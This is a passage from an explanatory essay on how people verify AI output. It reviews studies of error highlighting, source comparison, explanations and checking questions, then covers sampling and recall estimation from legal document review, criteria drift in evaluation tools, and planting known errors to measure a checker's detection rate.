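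The remaining signal is a comparison with sources. A plain provenance link, as in the linked visit notes, leaves that comparison to the reader. Software can also make the comparison and mark the statements that the source doesn't seem to support. This works only when there is a source, and it can't show whether the source is right.

### A zero the model had no doubts about

This invented function should convert a whole number to base 7, in which 10 is written as 13 (one seven and three ones):

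```
def base7(n):
    if n == 0:
        return "0"
    return base7(n // 7) + str(n % 7)
```

For 10, the function returns 013. It keeps dividing by 7 until it reaches zero, and then the third line adds a "0" at the front.

Marks based on token probability would probably miss this error. Returning "0" is the obvious continuation after `if n == 0`, so the model is likely to give it a high probability. The name `base7` is likely to get a lower one, since `to_base7` or `convert` would also work, but the name is harmless. A programmer who runs the function sees the extra zero and deletes it, so a system that predicts edits would mark the right character.

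*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared these two signals on a similar base-7 task and two others. This study is separate from the maze experiments, which had the same first author. In the base-7 code, the low-probability marks fell on correct words such as "if" and "return", while the marks for likely edits fell on a single token, the unwanted "0".

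Thirty employees of a large technology company corrected code that OpenAI's Codex model had written in 2022. Each had ten minutes for each of three tasks: one without marks, one with the low-probability tokens marked, and one with the likely edits marked. To find the likely edits, the researchers had asked nine other programmers to correct the same code, six on each task, and marked every token that at least four of the six had changed. Both kinds of marks covered about the same amount of code.

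| Average per task | No marks | Low-probability tokens marked | Likely edits marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time, in minutes | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Attempts that hit the time limit | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Tests passed by the final code | 38% | 30% | 50% |

Marking low-probability tokens gave no measurable benefit over showing no marks. One programmer "completely ignored" the marks because there were so many that they seemed like noise.

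Programmers worked significantly faster with the likely edits marked than with the low-probability marks. They were also faster than with no marks, but that difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.066), although they added significantly fewer characters. They also concentrated their edits on the marked code, keeping 35% of the marked tokens, while programmers who saw the same tokens without marks kept 54%. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that either kind of mark helped people produce more correct code.

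The likely-edit marks were also unrealistically good, because they came from people who had already corrected the same code. A commercial tool would have to predict edits to code that nobody has corrected yet. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what well-placed marks might achieve than of what a product can do now. Codex is also very old for a coding model.

There is some evidence that token probability may be a poor guide to errors. *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2020 analysis that found no correlation between a model's confidence scores and programming errors. But later experiments on how people use uncertainty marks had mixed results. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) cites one lab study in which highlighting the model's confidence helped people catch errors. In another, marking uncertain tokens reduced over-reliance,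 but such aids often slowed people down and didn't reliably help them rely on right answers and reject wrong ones.

### Better marks, similar results

If badly placed marks are the problem, marks made by human experts should work much better than automatic ones. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 42 professional translators, who corrected machine translations in two language directions. The study compared four types of highlighting for possible errors, including marks from a system trained to detect translation errors, marks based on the translation model's uncertainty, and marks made by people.

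The differences between human-made and automatic marks were modest. How much the marks helped depended heavily on the text's subject, the languages and the translator's speed. Sarti and colleagues conclude that there is a gap between the marks' accuracy and their usefulness to professionals.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the programming experiment, where better marks made people faster. A translator correcting a machine draft has to compare every sentence with the original anyway, so marks save her little searching. A programmer with ten minutes to fix a function that fails its tests may spend most of that time searching for the fault. If that explanation is right, marks should help most when people don't have time to read everything, which is also when they are most likely to miss an unmarked error.

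### Colours that people trust

Do and colleagues studied how the marks should look in two experiments with 208 participants in total. Participants saw a question, an AI's answer and a source text that they were told to treat as accurate. In the first experiment, 104 IBM employees saw an answer about the films Beyoncé had appeared in. The researchers wrote the answer and made about half of it false. They also assigned the factuality scores by hand, on a scale from 0 (red) to 1 (green).

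Participants compared a plain answer with three designs. One coloured the whole answer, one highlighted only the parts that scored below 0.5, and one added numbers and coloured underlines. Each design had two versions, one scoring single terms and the other whole phrases. Participants' favourite was the version that coloured every phrase. They said it made accuracy easier to judge than the plain answer did. Their trust in the AI rose when they saw the scores.

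Nobody had to find an error, so the study doesn't show which design helps people catch the most errors. The scores were made by hand to match the source, so the study also doesn't show what happens when a false phrase is marked green. Marking it green could do more harm than leaving it unmarked, because green suggests that somebody has checked a phrase the reader might otherwise have questioned.

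*Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used real scores and recorded what people did. Twenty-six creative professionals developed climate stories with an AI that quoted from 162 research documents. In one of their two sessions, software compared each quotation with the source and underlined it in green for a strong match, yellow for a partial one and red for a weak one. Clicking a quotation opened the source at the right place.

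Participants hovered over citations about six times as often with the underlines (21.4 times per person, compared with 3.5). The comparison is uneven because the underlines gave them many more things to point at. Of the 555 hovers in that session, 525 were on underlines and 30 were on the numbered citation badges that both versions had, compared with about 90 on the badges without the underlines. People opened sources slightly more often with the underlines (2.6 times on average, compared with 1.8), but the difference wasn't significant.

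The colours directed readers' attention. Among the 18 people who hovered over both kinds of underline, the doubtful quotations got more than three times as many hovers per quotation as the well-matched ones. Xu and colleagues checked all 84 doubtful quotations, which had a yellow or red underline, and found that 79 were wrong, including 37 that the AI had made up.

They didn't check the other 1,256 quotations. If only 2% of those were wrong, that would add about 25 errors, and the marks would have covered roughly three quarters of all errors. A quotation that matches its source perfectly can still be a poor basis for a story. One participant complained of outdated sources, and software that looks for matching words would give a green underline to an accurate quotation from an outdated report.

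### Less trust, same editing

PaperTrail splits an AI's answer and the scientific papers behind it into claims, then shows which claims in the answer have evidence and which don't. It also lists claims from the papers that the answer left out. Most marks can't show these omissions because the answer contains no text to highlight.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested PaperTrail with 26 NASA researchers, who edited AI drafts that discussed four papers on Mars exploration. In one task they corrected a summary of about 300 words, and in the other a defence of one paper against criticism. Each person used PaperTrail for one task and ordinary source links for the other.

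| Average result | Source links | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI, out of 7 | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Similarity of the final text to the AI's draft, out of 1 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in the result, out of 7 | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability, out of 7 | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Trust in the AI and usability fell significantly with PaperTrail, but participants' confidence and editing, including how much of the AI's text they kept, didn't change measurably. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that participants may have spent their effort learning a new interface in the roughly 20 minutes they had for each task.

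The amount of editing is a rough measure, though, because the similarity score hardly changes when someone corrects one false number but changes a lot when they rewrite a clumsy but accurate paragraph. Nobody counted errors, so the researchers could have fixed more of them with PaperTrail without the score showing it. PaperTrail can also miss claims, and it can't warn readers about a false claim it hasn't extracted. In tests on two existing collections, it extracted 88% of the reference claims in one and 62% in the other, where a language model had written the reference list.

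Xu's underlines and PaperTrail both compare AI output with sources, but trust rose with the underlines and fell with PaperTrail. One reason may be that about 94% of Xu's quotations got a green underline, whereas PaperTrail repeatedly flagged unsupported claims and omissions. If so, a change in trust reflects how favorable the marks are and is little help in judging whether people check the output well.

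### The evidence or an opinion about it

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian research agency CSIRO, counted errors. They gave 162 people recruited online 15 answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. For each answer, participants could open either the full article, the three paragraphs whose words best matched the answer, or a language model's explanation, depending on their group.

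| Result | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught | about 74% | about 81% | about 41% |
| False alarms | about 9% | about 16% | about 2% |

The last two rows are calculated from the rows above them, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

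The explanations nearly halved the time people took, and the share of correct judgements didn't differ significantly between the groups. But people with explanations missed more than half of the errors, significantly more than either of the other groups. They also trusted the AI more (5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the full article and 4.3 for the paragraphs) and rated the help they got as more useful than people with the full article did.

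The test put explanations at a disadvantage. The researchers prompted the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, but told participants that a different AI would check whether the answer was correct. Despite this prompt, the model sometimes said that the answer was wrong. Irons and colleagues suggest that explanations giving the case for and against an answer might work better.

Showing paragraphs worked well, as one would expect from Fok and Weld's argument about verifiability. The advantage was less clear for answers that combined information from several parts of the article, such as a list of threats to the animal. Three paragraphs can't reliably show that such a list is complete, and accuracy on these answers was lower with the paragraphs than with the full article, though not significantly.

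The detection rates also apply only to people who opened the help. Irons and colleagues excluded articles for which participants hadn't opened it, and replaced participants who skipped it too often. This made the comparison of the three kinds of help cleaner, but some people at work will never open the help.

### Ten errors, six of them marked

Suppose a report has 100 sentences, 10 of which contain an error. Software marks 15 sentences, including 6 of the 10 with errors. Checking a sentence properly takes 2 minutes and reveals an error, if there is one, 70% of the time. Skimming takes half a minute and reveals an error 30% of the time.

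| What the reader does | Time | Errors found, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Checks all 100 sentences | 200 minutes | 7.0 |
| Checks only the 15 marked sentences | 30 minutes | 4.2 |
| Checks the marked sentences and skims the rest | 72.5 minutes | 5.4 |
| Has no marks and checks 15 sentences at random | 30 minutes | 1.1 |

A reader who has only half an hour finds four times as many errors with the marks as without them. A reader who would otherwise have checked everything saves 170 minutes by following the marks, but finds 2.8 fewer errors. Even if she caught every error in the marked sentences, she would still miss four in the unmarked ones.

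Checking the other 85 sentences takes about an hour for each extra error found, which is worthwhile only if missing an error would be worse than losing an hour. The comparison also assumes that she stays alert for all 200 minutes. If her detection rate over the whole report dropped to 42%, she would find 4.2 errors, no more than if she had checked only the marked sentences.

In practice, she doesn't know that the marks cover six errors in ten. To estimate that share, someone has to check unmarked sentences too, for instance a random sample.

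The unmarked errors may also be harder to find than the marked ones. Software that relies on the model's uncertainty misses what the model gets wrong consistently, and those errors may well sound plausible to the reader too. In the RELIC study, one participant clicked on an unhighlighted sentence and found that none of the other answers supported its claim that Featherstone had succeeded after much trial and error. He kept the claim because it made sense to him. Another participant said that the highlighted text took "almost all my attention", so he ignored the list of claims.

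The programming experiment shows no sign that marks caused similar neglect of unmarked code. Programmers who saw the likely edits marked kept 87% of the unmarked tokens, while programmers without marks kept 79% of all tokens, a difference that Vasconcelos and colleagues report as significant. But the 79% includes the faulty tokens that the marks would have covered, which the published averages imply were about 23% of the code. If those tokens are excluded, the programmers without marks also kept about 87% of the rest.

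Still, programmers could easily stop too early. In the invented function, deleting the marked "0" fixes every number except zero, for which the function now returns nothing. Similarly, in the experiment, removing the marked token was enough to pass all the tests but left one unusual case wrong. Three of the nine people with likely edits marked submitted this faulty code, as did three of ten with low-probability marks and two of eleven without marks. Those with likely edits marked submitted it sooner, after 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 9.1 for those with low-probability marks and 7.5 for those without marks. These counts are far too small to show that the marks caused the mistake.

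### Letting the model write the questions

A list of questions can send readers to parts of an answer that a highlight would miss. It can also prompt them to look for something the answer leaves out, such as a case for zero. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can write useful questions about its own answers.

Researchers paid 106 freelancers to judge 48 questions each, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants first saw GPT-4's argument for one answer, which was correct 75% of the time, and then researched online for about 20 minutes without AI. Half the participants also got a list of checking questions from GPT-4, ranked by priority.

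In one example, GPT-4 had to choose between two Lojban translations of a sentence about crying at a funeral. Its first two checking questions were about the exact meanings of *klaku* and *krixa*, the words that distinguished the two options. It had translated them as "cry" and "scream", so looking them up in a dictionary would largely settle which option was right. Later questions were about idioms and other ways to phrase the sentence, which could easily take up the checker's 20 minutes without helping her choose.

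People with the checking questions were right 73% of the time, and people without them 74%. The difference wasn't significant, and the questions didn't help in the cases where GPT-4 was wrong either. A person who accepted every answer would have scored 75%. In an extra group, ten people who did their own research without seeing the AI's answer scored 73%.

The quality of the questions may partly explain this. Experts thought only about 40% of them were likely to help a non-expert's research. For the wrong answers, they judged that at least one question on each list would point in a useful direction, but participants had to pick it out from about six. A newer model might write better questions.

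Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes, may be harder to fix. After their research, people in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that finding support for any one claim in the answer may have made people more confident in its conclusion. In the Lojban example, someone who confirms that the opening words mean "At the funeral" has learned nothing about which translation is right, because both begin the same way.

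In an earlier experiment in the same paper, 192 people each answered four questions after chatting with an AI model. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Reading these arguments made no significant difference to overall accuracy, but when the model's own choice was wrong, people who had read them were right more often. This second result comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs repeating. If it is confirmed, an interface might help more by showing the best case against an answer than by adding more questions about it.

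## Checking a sample of many outputs

Marks and checking questions can help with an answer that somebody reads. But a user who runs one instruction over 20,000 items will never open most of the answers, so she has to judge the whole batch from the few she opens. Checking 300 answers corrects at most the errors in those 300. Such a spot-check mainly helps her decide whether to accept the batch, rewrite the instruction and run it again, or read everything.

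Lawyers have long dealt with this problem. In American lawsuits, each side can ask the other for documents that bear on the case, and a large company may have to search millions of emails. Software can sort them into relevant and irrelevant, so that people read only some of them. A court first approved machine learning for this work in 2012, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, a 2026 law review article by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues. (Three of its five authors work for Relativity, which sells such software.) The side that requested the documents wants to know how many relevant ones the review missed. Nobody can count those without reading everything, so lawyers estimate the number from random samples.

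### How many items to open

If a share *p* of the outputs is wrong, a randomly chosen output is right with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* of them are all right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of meeting at least one error is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Items opened | 5% of outputs wrong | 1% wrong | 0.1% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 1% |
| 50 | 92% | 39% | 5% |
| 299 | over 99.9% | 95% | 26% |
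| 2,995 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 95% |

Someone who glances at ten outputs will usually see nothing wrong even if one in twenty is bad. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, she needs to check 299 outputs if 1% are wrong, and 2,995 if 0.1% are wrong. The size of the batch hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. In a smaller batch she needs fewer; if 3 outputs in a batch of 300 are wrong, she needs to check only 189.

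A batch can contain errors even if a sample from it has none. To estimate the highest error rate *p* that is still plausible after checking *n* items and finding no errors, a reviewer can set (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 5% and solve for *p*, which gives roughly 3/*n*. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend this shortcut, the "Rule of Three", for samples in which lawyers find nothing. After 300 items without errors, the reviewer can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the batch is wrong, which could still mean 200 errors in a batch of 20,000.

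All of this assumes that she notices every error she opens. If her detection rate is *h*, she must replace *p* with *h* × *p*. The 299 items become 598 at a detection rate of 50%, and about 2,200 at 13.6%, the rate for Anthropic's testers. The upper limit after a clean sample also rises, from 3/*n* to 3/(*h* × *n*). A careless checker reports many clean samples, which can be mistaken for evidence of few errors unless somebody has measured *h*.

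### The chicken protocol

The best-known way of sampling a document review comes from a dispute over the price of chicken. *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), an order of the federal district court for northern Illinois, told each company to divide its documents into three piles once it believed it had found nearly everything relevant:

- the accepted pile, which the review had marked as relevant
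- the rejected pile, which a person had read and marked as irrelevant
- the unread pile, which the software had excluded, so that nobody had read it

The company draws 500 documents at random from the accepted pile, 500 from the rejected pile and 2,000 from the unread pile. If people read everything without the software's help, there is no unread pile, and the company draws 500 accepted and 2,500 rejected documents. It then mixes the 3,000 documents and removes any sign of which pile each came from, so that a lawyer who knows the case can mark each one as relevant or irrelevant without knowing the earlier decision.

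Here is the estimate with invented numbers for a collection of a million documents:

| Pile | Documents | In the sample | Relevant in the sample | Estimated relevant in the pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 60,000 | 500 | 450 | 54,000 |
| Rejected | 40,000 | 500 | 20 | 1,600 |
| Unread | 900,000 | 2,000 | 20 | 9,000 |

The review found about 54,000 relevant documents and missed about 10,600. Its *recall*, the detection rate of the whole review, is 54,000 ÷ 64,600, or 84%.

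Most of the uncertainty comes from the unread pile, where each relevant document found in the sample represents 450 unread ones. The lawyer found 20, but 13 or 30 would not have been surprising. That alone means true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 88%.

According to the order, a recall of about 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review, but adequacy also depends on whether the missed documents are new and important or near-copies of emails that the other side already has. The company therefore has to hand over the table of results and every missed document found in the sample, unless the document is legally privileged. That seems wise, because one missed memo about fixing prices could matter more than 10,000 missed duplicates. A federal court in Virginia used similar wording in *In re Peanut Farmers Antitrust Litigation* (2020).

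The lawyer who judges the sample can also make mistakes. If she overlooked the same share of relevant documents in every pile, the estimated counts would all shrink in proportion and the estimated recall would not change. But the documents that the review missed are probably harder to recognise. Suppose the true recall is 84%, and she recognises 95% of the relevant documents in the accepted pile but only half of those in the other two. The estimated recall would then be 91%. False alarms lower the estimate. If she wrongly marked just 0.5% of the irrelevant unread documents as relevant, that would add nearly 4,500 false misses and bring the estimate down to 78%.

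Experts make mistakes too. Ahmadia and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which human reviewers missed between 20% and 75% of relevant documents, and they warn against treating human review as a gold standard. The Illinois court seems to have shared this concern, since its protocol applies whether software or people sorted the documents.

### A small share of a very large pile

Some lawyers sample only the documents that the review discarded and report the share that are relevant, which they call *elusion*. This share can be low even when the review missed many of the relevant documents. In an example from Ahmadia and colleagues, 5% of 900,000 discarded documents are relevant, or 45,000 documents. The review had found only 55,000 relevant documents, so its recall was 55%.

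When relevant documents are rare, even a large sample leaves a lot of doubt about recall. In another of their examples, about 10,000 of 500,000 documents are relevant. The review marks 8,500 as relevant, and lawyers sample 1,500 of the rest and find 10 that are relevant. The elusion is 0.67% and the estimated recall is 67%, with a 95% confidence interval from 41% to 83%. The real uncertainty is larger, because the 10,000 is itself an estimate from an earlier sample and the calculation treats it as exact.

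*The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, on the blog of ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, recommends sampling the accepted and rejected documents as well as the unread ones. The chicken protocol does this, so it doesn't need a separate guess at the total.

Lawyers also often say that a sample of 385 documents is enough to measure recall to within five percentage points. Ahmadia and colleagues point out that the sample must include 385 relevant documents. If only 2% of the collection is relevant, a random sample would need about 19,000 documents to contain that many.

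### Random, stratified and risk-weighted samples

In a *random sample*, every item has the same chance of selection, so the share of errors in the sample is a fair estimate of the share in the batch. A *stratified sample* combines separate random samples from several groups, such as the three piles. In a *risk-weighted sample*, riskier items have a higher chance of selection, and that chance is recorded.

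Suppose a user has 10,000 outputs. The source text was hard to read for 1,000 of them, and 10% of those are wrong. Of the other 9,000, 0.5% are wrong, which makes 145 errors in total. She has time to check 300 outputs and notices every error in the ones she checks.

| How she picks 300 | Risky items | Other items | Errors met, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 30 | 270 | 4.4 |
| Stratified, half from each group | 150 | 150 | 15.8 |
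| Risk-weighted | 240 | 60 | 24.3 |
| Risky items only | 300 | 0 | 30.0 |

If she wants to fix errors, she should check the risky items. But then she learns nothing about the other 9,000, which contain 45 errors. A reader who checks only marked sentences likewise learns nothing about the unmarked ones.

The risk-weighted sample lets her estimate the total number of errors as long as she weights the ones she finds. A risky item had a 24% chance of selection, so each error among the risky items counts as about four. Any other item had a 1 in 150 chance, so each error there counts as 150. Without the weights, she would conclude that 8% of the batch was wrong, when the true figure is 1.45%. With only two levels of risk, this is a stratified sample with unequal parts, but if every item has a risk score, each can have its own chance of selection.

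These samples are unlikely to catch rare, severe errors, such as the sudden losses in repeatedly edited documents, unless the risk score happens to flag them. If one output in 10,000 is disastrous, a random sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including it.

For most lawsuits, Ahmadia and colleagues recommend one random sample from the whole collection. In the invented chicken example, such a sample of 3,000 documents would measure recall to within roughly five percentage points, about as precisely as the court's three samples. But only about 120 of the documents would come from the rejected pile, instead of 500, so the lawyers would learn much less about how often their own reviewers had made mistakes.

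### When a language model makes the final decision

Older review software learns from documents that lawyers have already labelled. With generative AI, lawyers write an instruction describing what is relevant, and a language model applies it to each document. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend trying the instruction on a small, varied set of documents and revising it until the results look right. An expert then judges a fresh random sample of about 1,000 documents, and the lawyers run the instruction on the full set only if the model does well enough on that sample. They sample again at the end, because new documents may have arrived and people may have overruled some of the model's decisions.

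The fresh sample is important because an instruction will naturally do well on the documents people used to improve it. Testing before the full run is also much less trouble than finding out afterwards that a million decisions are unreliable. But if 2% of documents are relevant, a sample of 1,000 contains only about 20 relevant ones. If the model finds 16 of those, its recall could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. Ahmadia and colleagues do say that their figure assumes enough relevant documents.

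They also recommend showing the expert, after she has judged the sample blind, the cases where she disagreed with the software and letting her change her mind. This step needs more care. She may well correct some real mistakes, but she sees only the disagreements, so every change moves her towards the software's answer, and the software's measured accuracy can only rise. They recommend logging each change, which would make it possible to report the accuracy both before and after the changes.

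Courts differ on how much of this the other side gets to see. JD Supra's *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases* describes a June 2025 ruling in the Uber sexual assault litigation that let Uber check samples of the plaintiffs' social media activity to test their lawyers' decisions about what was relevant.

The plaintiffs in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, decided in July 2026, got much less. Toal, Chepiga and Gotler (2026), in *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*, explain that LinkedIn first narrowed its files with 25 search strings. Relativity's language-model tool, aiR, then made the final decisions about relevance, and people checked samples of each type of decision. The plaintiffs asked for the elusion estimates, the error rate and the number of human checkers. The court refused because they had cited only the size of the review, 204,444 documents, and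 no specific deficiency.

That is awkward for the other side, because a deficiency would be most likely to show up in the figures it can't see. Toal and colleagues, who are litigators, say that sampling and validation were part of what made LinkedIn's process defensible. But the decision shows only that the court accepted a process that included sampling, and it doesn't give the number of errors LinkedIn's checkers found. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal Magistrate Judge Treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR Workflow as TAR* says the decision doesn't bind other courts, and reports that a retired judge calls it the first federal decision to accept generative AI in this role.

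A sample of the model's decisions also cannot reveal any relevant documents that the search strings removed before the model processed them. The chicken protocol has the same limit, because it starts from the documents that remain after any keyword search and assumes that this collection is complete.

Cameron (2026), in *Legalweek’s GenAI mock courtroom may be the warning nobody heeded*, objected when the judge in a mock hearing accepted generative AI review based on its recall and precision (the share of accepted documents that are relevant). These figures need to be reported with the sample sizes, the uncertainty and a check of what the review missed, but if there were no figures at all, the other side would have to take the process on trust.

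Researchers now check language models in a similar way when they use them to sort scientific papers. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of ways to improve AI-written code, used a model to decide which papers to include. An engineer then judged random samples of the same papers without seeing the model's decisions. The engineer and the model agreed on 91.4% of 322 titles and abstracts, and on 80.1% of 186 decisions about full papers.

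The worst mistake in a literature review is to exclude a relevant paper. Of the 53 titles and abstracts that the engineer would have included, the model had excluded 2, or 3.8%. With so few relevant papers in the sample, the true rate could be from about 0.5% to 13%. Publishing the counts lets readers calculate this range.

### Users who discover their standards while grading

The lawyers in these cases have a written request that defines what counts as relevant. People who run their own instruction over a batch often start with only a rough idea of what a good output looks like. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) presents EvalGen, a tool for people in this position.

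EvalGen helps a developer write automatic checks for a batch of outputs. A language model suggests criteria, such as a maximum length, and the developer edits the list. The model then writes several versions of a check for each criterion, as code or as an instruction for another language model. Meanwhile, the developer grades a sample of outputs with a thumbs up or down. EvalGen keeps the version of each check that agrees best with those grades. It also reports what share of bad outputs the checks caught and what share of good ones they wrongly failed.

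Nine practitioners tried it on a task in which a model had picked out the well-known people, companies and other entities in 100 tweets. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading changed their criteria, an effect Shankar and colleagues call *criteria drift*. Two participants at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to pass those in which most of the entities were proper nouns. Another had to decide whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet mentioned Nike only in the hashtag #Nike, and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." One participant gave some outputs a bad grade just to be consistent with earlier grades.

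Criteria drift is a problem for the sampling formulas because they assume that *p* is fixed. If a user relaxes her standard halfway through 300 items, her count of errors mixes two standards. She can go back and regrade, as several participants wanted to. A better way is to do as the lawyers do and settle the criteria on one sample, then draw a fresh one to estimate how many outputs fail them. One participant who had started with the criteria said the tool should make everyone look at 20 or more examples first.

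The study also shows how people choose what to spot-check when nobody tells them. Participants looked over the table of outputs before they started. The two who graded before choosing criteria stopped after five to ten outputs. Later, some participants stopped grading after ten outputs, while others continued for up to ten minutes. After the finished checks had run on all 100 outputs, eight of the nine participants looked mainly for outputs that had failed a check, and one went through the table row by row. The eight could find false alarms this way, but not bad outputs that had passed every check. Their approach was the opposite of an elusion test, in which reviewers look only at discarded items.

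They had good reason to look at the passed outputs too. In a separate test on summaries of medical conversations, the researchers gave EvalGen 16 graded outputs, and the checks it chose caught only a third of the 27 bad summaries. On product descriptions, its checks caught 73% of the 49 bad outputs but also rejected 39% of the good ones.

Shankar and colleagues also compared ways of choosing the 16 outputs to grade. When they chose at random, the quality of the resulting checks varied a lot across ten trials. Quality was consistently higher when they used the checks' own results to choose outputs that looked likely to be bad, likely to be good, or a mixture of the two. A sample chosen this way can therefore be better for building checks, but its share of bad outputs is a poor estimate of the share in the whole batch.

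*Steering Semantic Data Processing With DocWrangler* (2025) presents DocWrangler, a tool for running language-model instructions over collections of documents. It lets users write notes as they work, helps them improve their instructions, and can split one operation into smaller ones. The user study and online release showed that people often ran an instruction to learn about their data or about what the model could do. This fits with criteria drift. It also means that the outputs people read along the way helped shape the instruction, so they are a poor test of its final version.

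### Bombs that exist only on the screen

Every estimate in this section depends on how many errors the checker notices, and an ordinary sample can't measure that. Airports measure how many threats their security officers notice by using *threat image projection*, in which the X-ray machine occasionally adds a prerecorded image of a weapon or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag and records whether the officer reports it. The idea is older than airport screening, and Schwaninger and Wales, in *One Year Later*, trace it to a 1964 discussion of people who monitored radar or inspected factory goods.

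Real bombs are so rare that an officer could work for years without seeing one, so her employer can't judge her skill by how many she finds. Planted images give her something to find, and her employer can count how many she catches. They can also show when attention slips. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, describes a study of planted images at airport checkpoints in which officers' performance fell after ten minutes when the workload was high.

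The airport research also shows what can go wrong. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling a lot of data before judging any officer. An officer who catches 8 of 10 planted items could have a true detection rate from 44% to 97%. If she catches 160 of 200, the range narrows to between 74% and 85%. The study also recommends using a large library of images that represent the items officers are supposed to find, and accounting for how difficult each image is. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger point out in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that some planted images look artificial. If officers learn to recognise the fakes, their scores will reflect that skill rather than their ability to detect real threats.

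The same method would work for AI output. Suppose a manager takes a random sample of 600 outputs and mixes in 50 that she has deliberately made wrong. The checker catches 35 of the 50, a detection rate of 70%, and also finds 6 real errors. The sample then probably contains 6 ÷ 0.7, or between 8 and 9, real errors, which is an error rate of about 1.4% rather than the 1% given by the raw count. With only 50 planted errors, the detection rate is uncertain, so the sample could contain anywhere from 7 to 11 real errors. Chance in which outputs were sampled adds further uncertainty to the error rate.

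Planting errors also raises the share of wrong outputs the checker sees from about 1.4% to 9%, which probably keeps her more alert. This helps if the manager plants errors all the time, but if the manager does it only once a year, she will probably overestimate how well the checker does on other days. The manager also has to plant the errors in a copy, because a planted wrong dose that the checker misses in a real letter goes to the patient, whereas a fake bomb missed on an X-ray screen disappears by itself.

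Choosing which errors to plant is harder. Changing 15 to 50 takes a few seconds, so a manager in a hurry will plant a lot of wrong numbers. If the model's real mistakes are mostly omissions, a checker who is good with numbers could catch nearly every planted error and still miss most of the real ones. The manager would do better to plant mistakes the model has actually made, though these will include only the kinds that somebody has already noticed.
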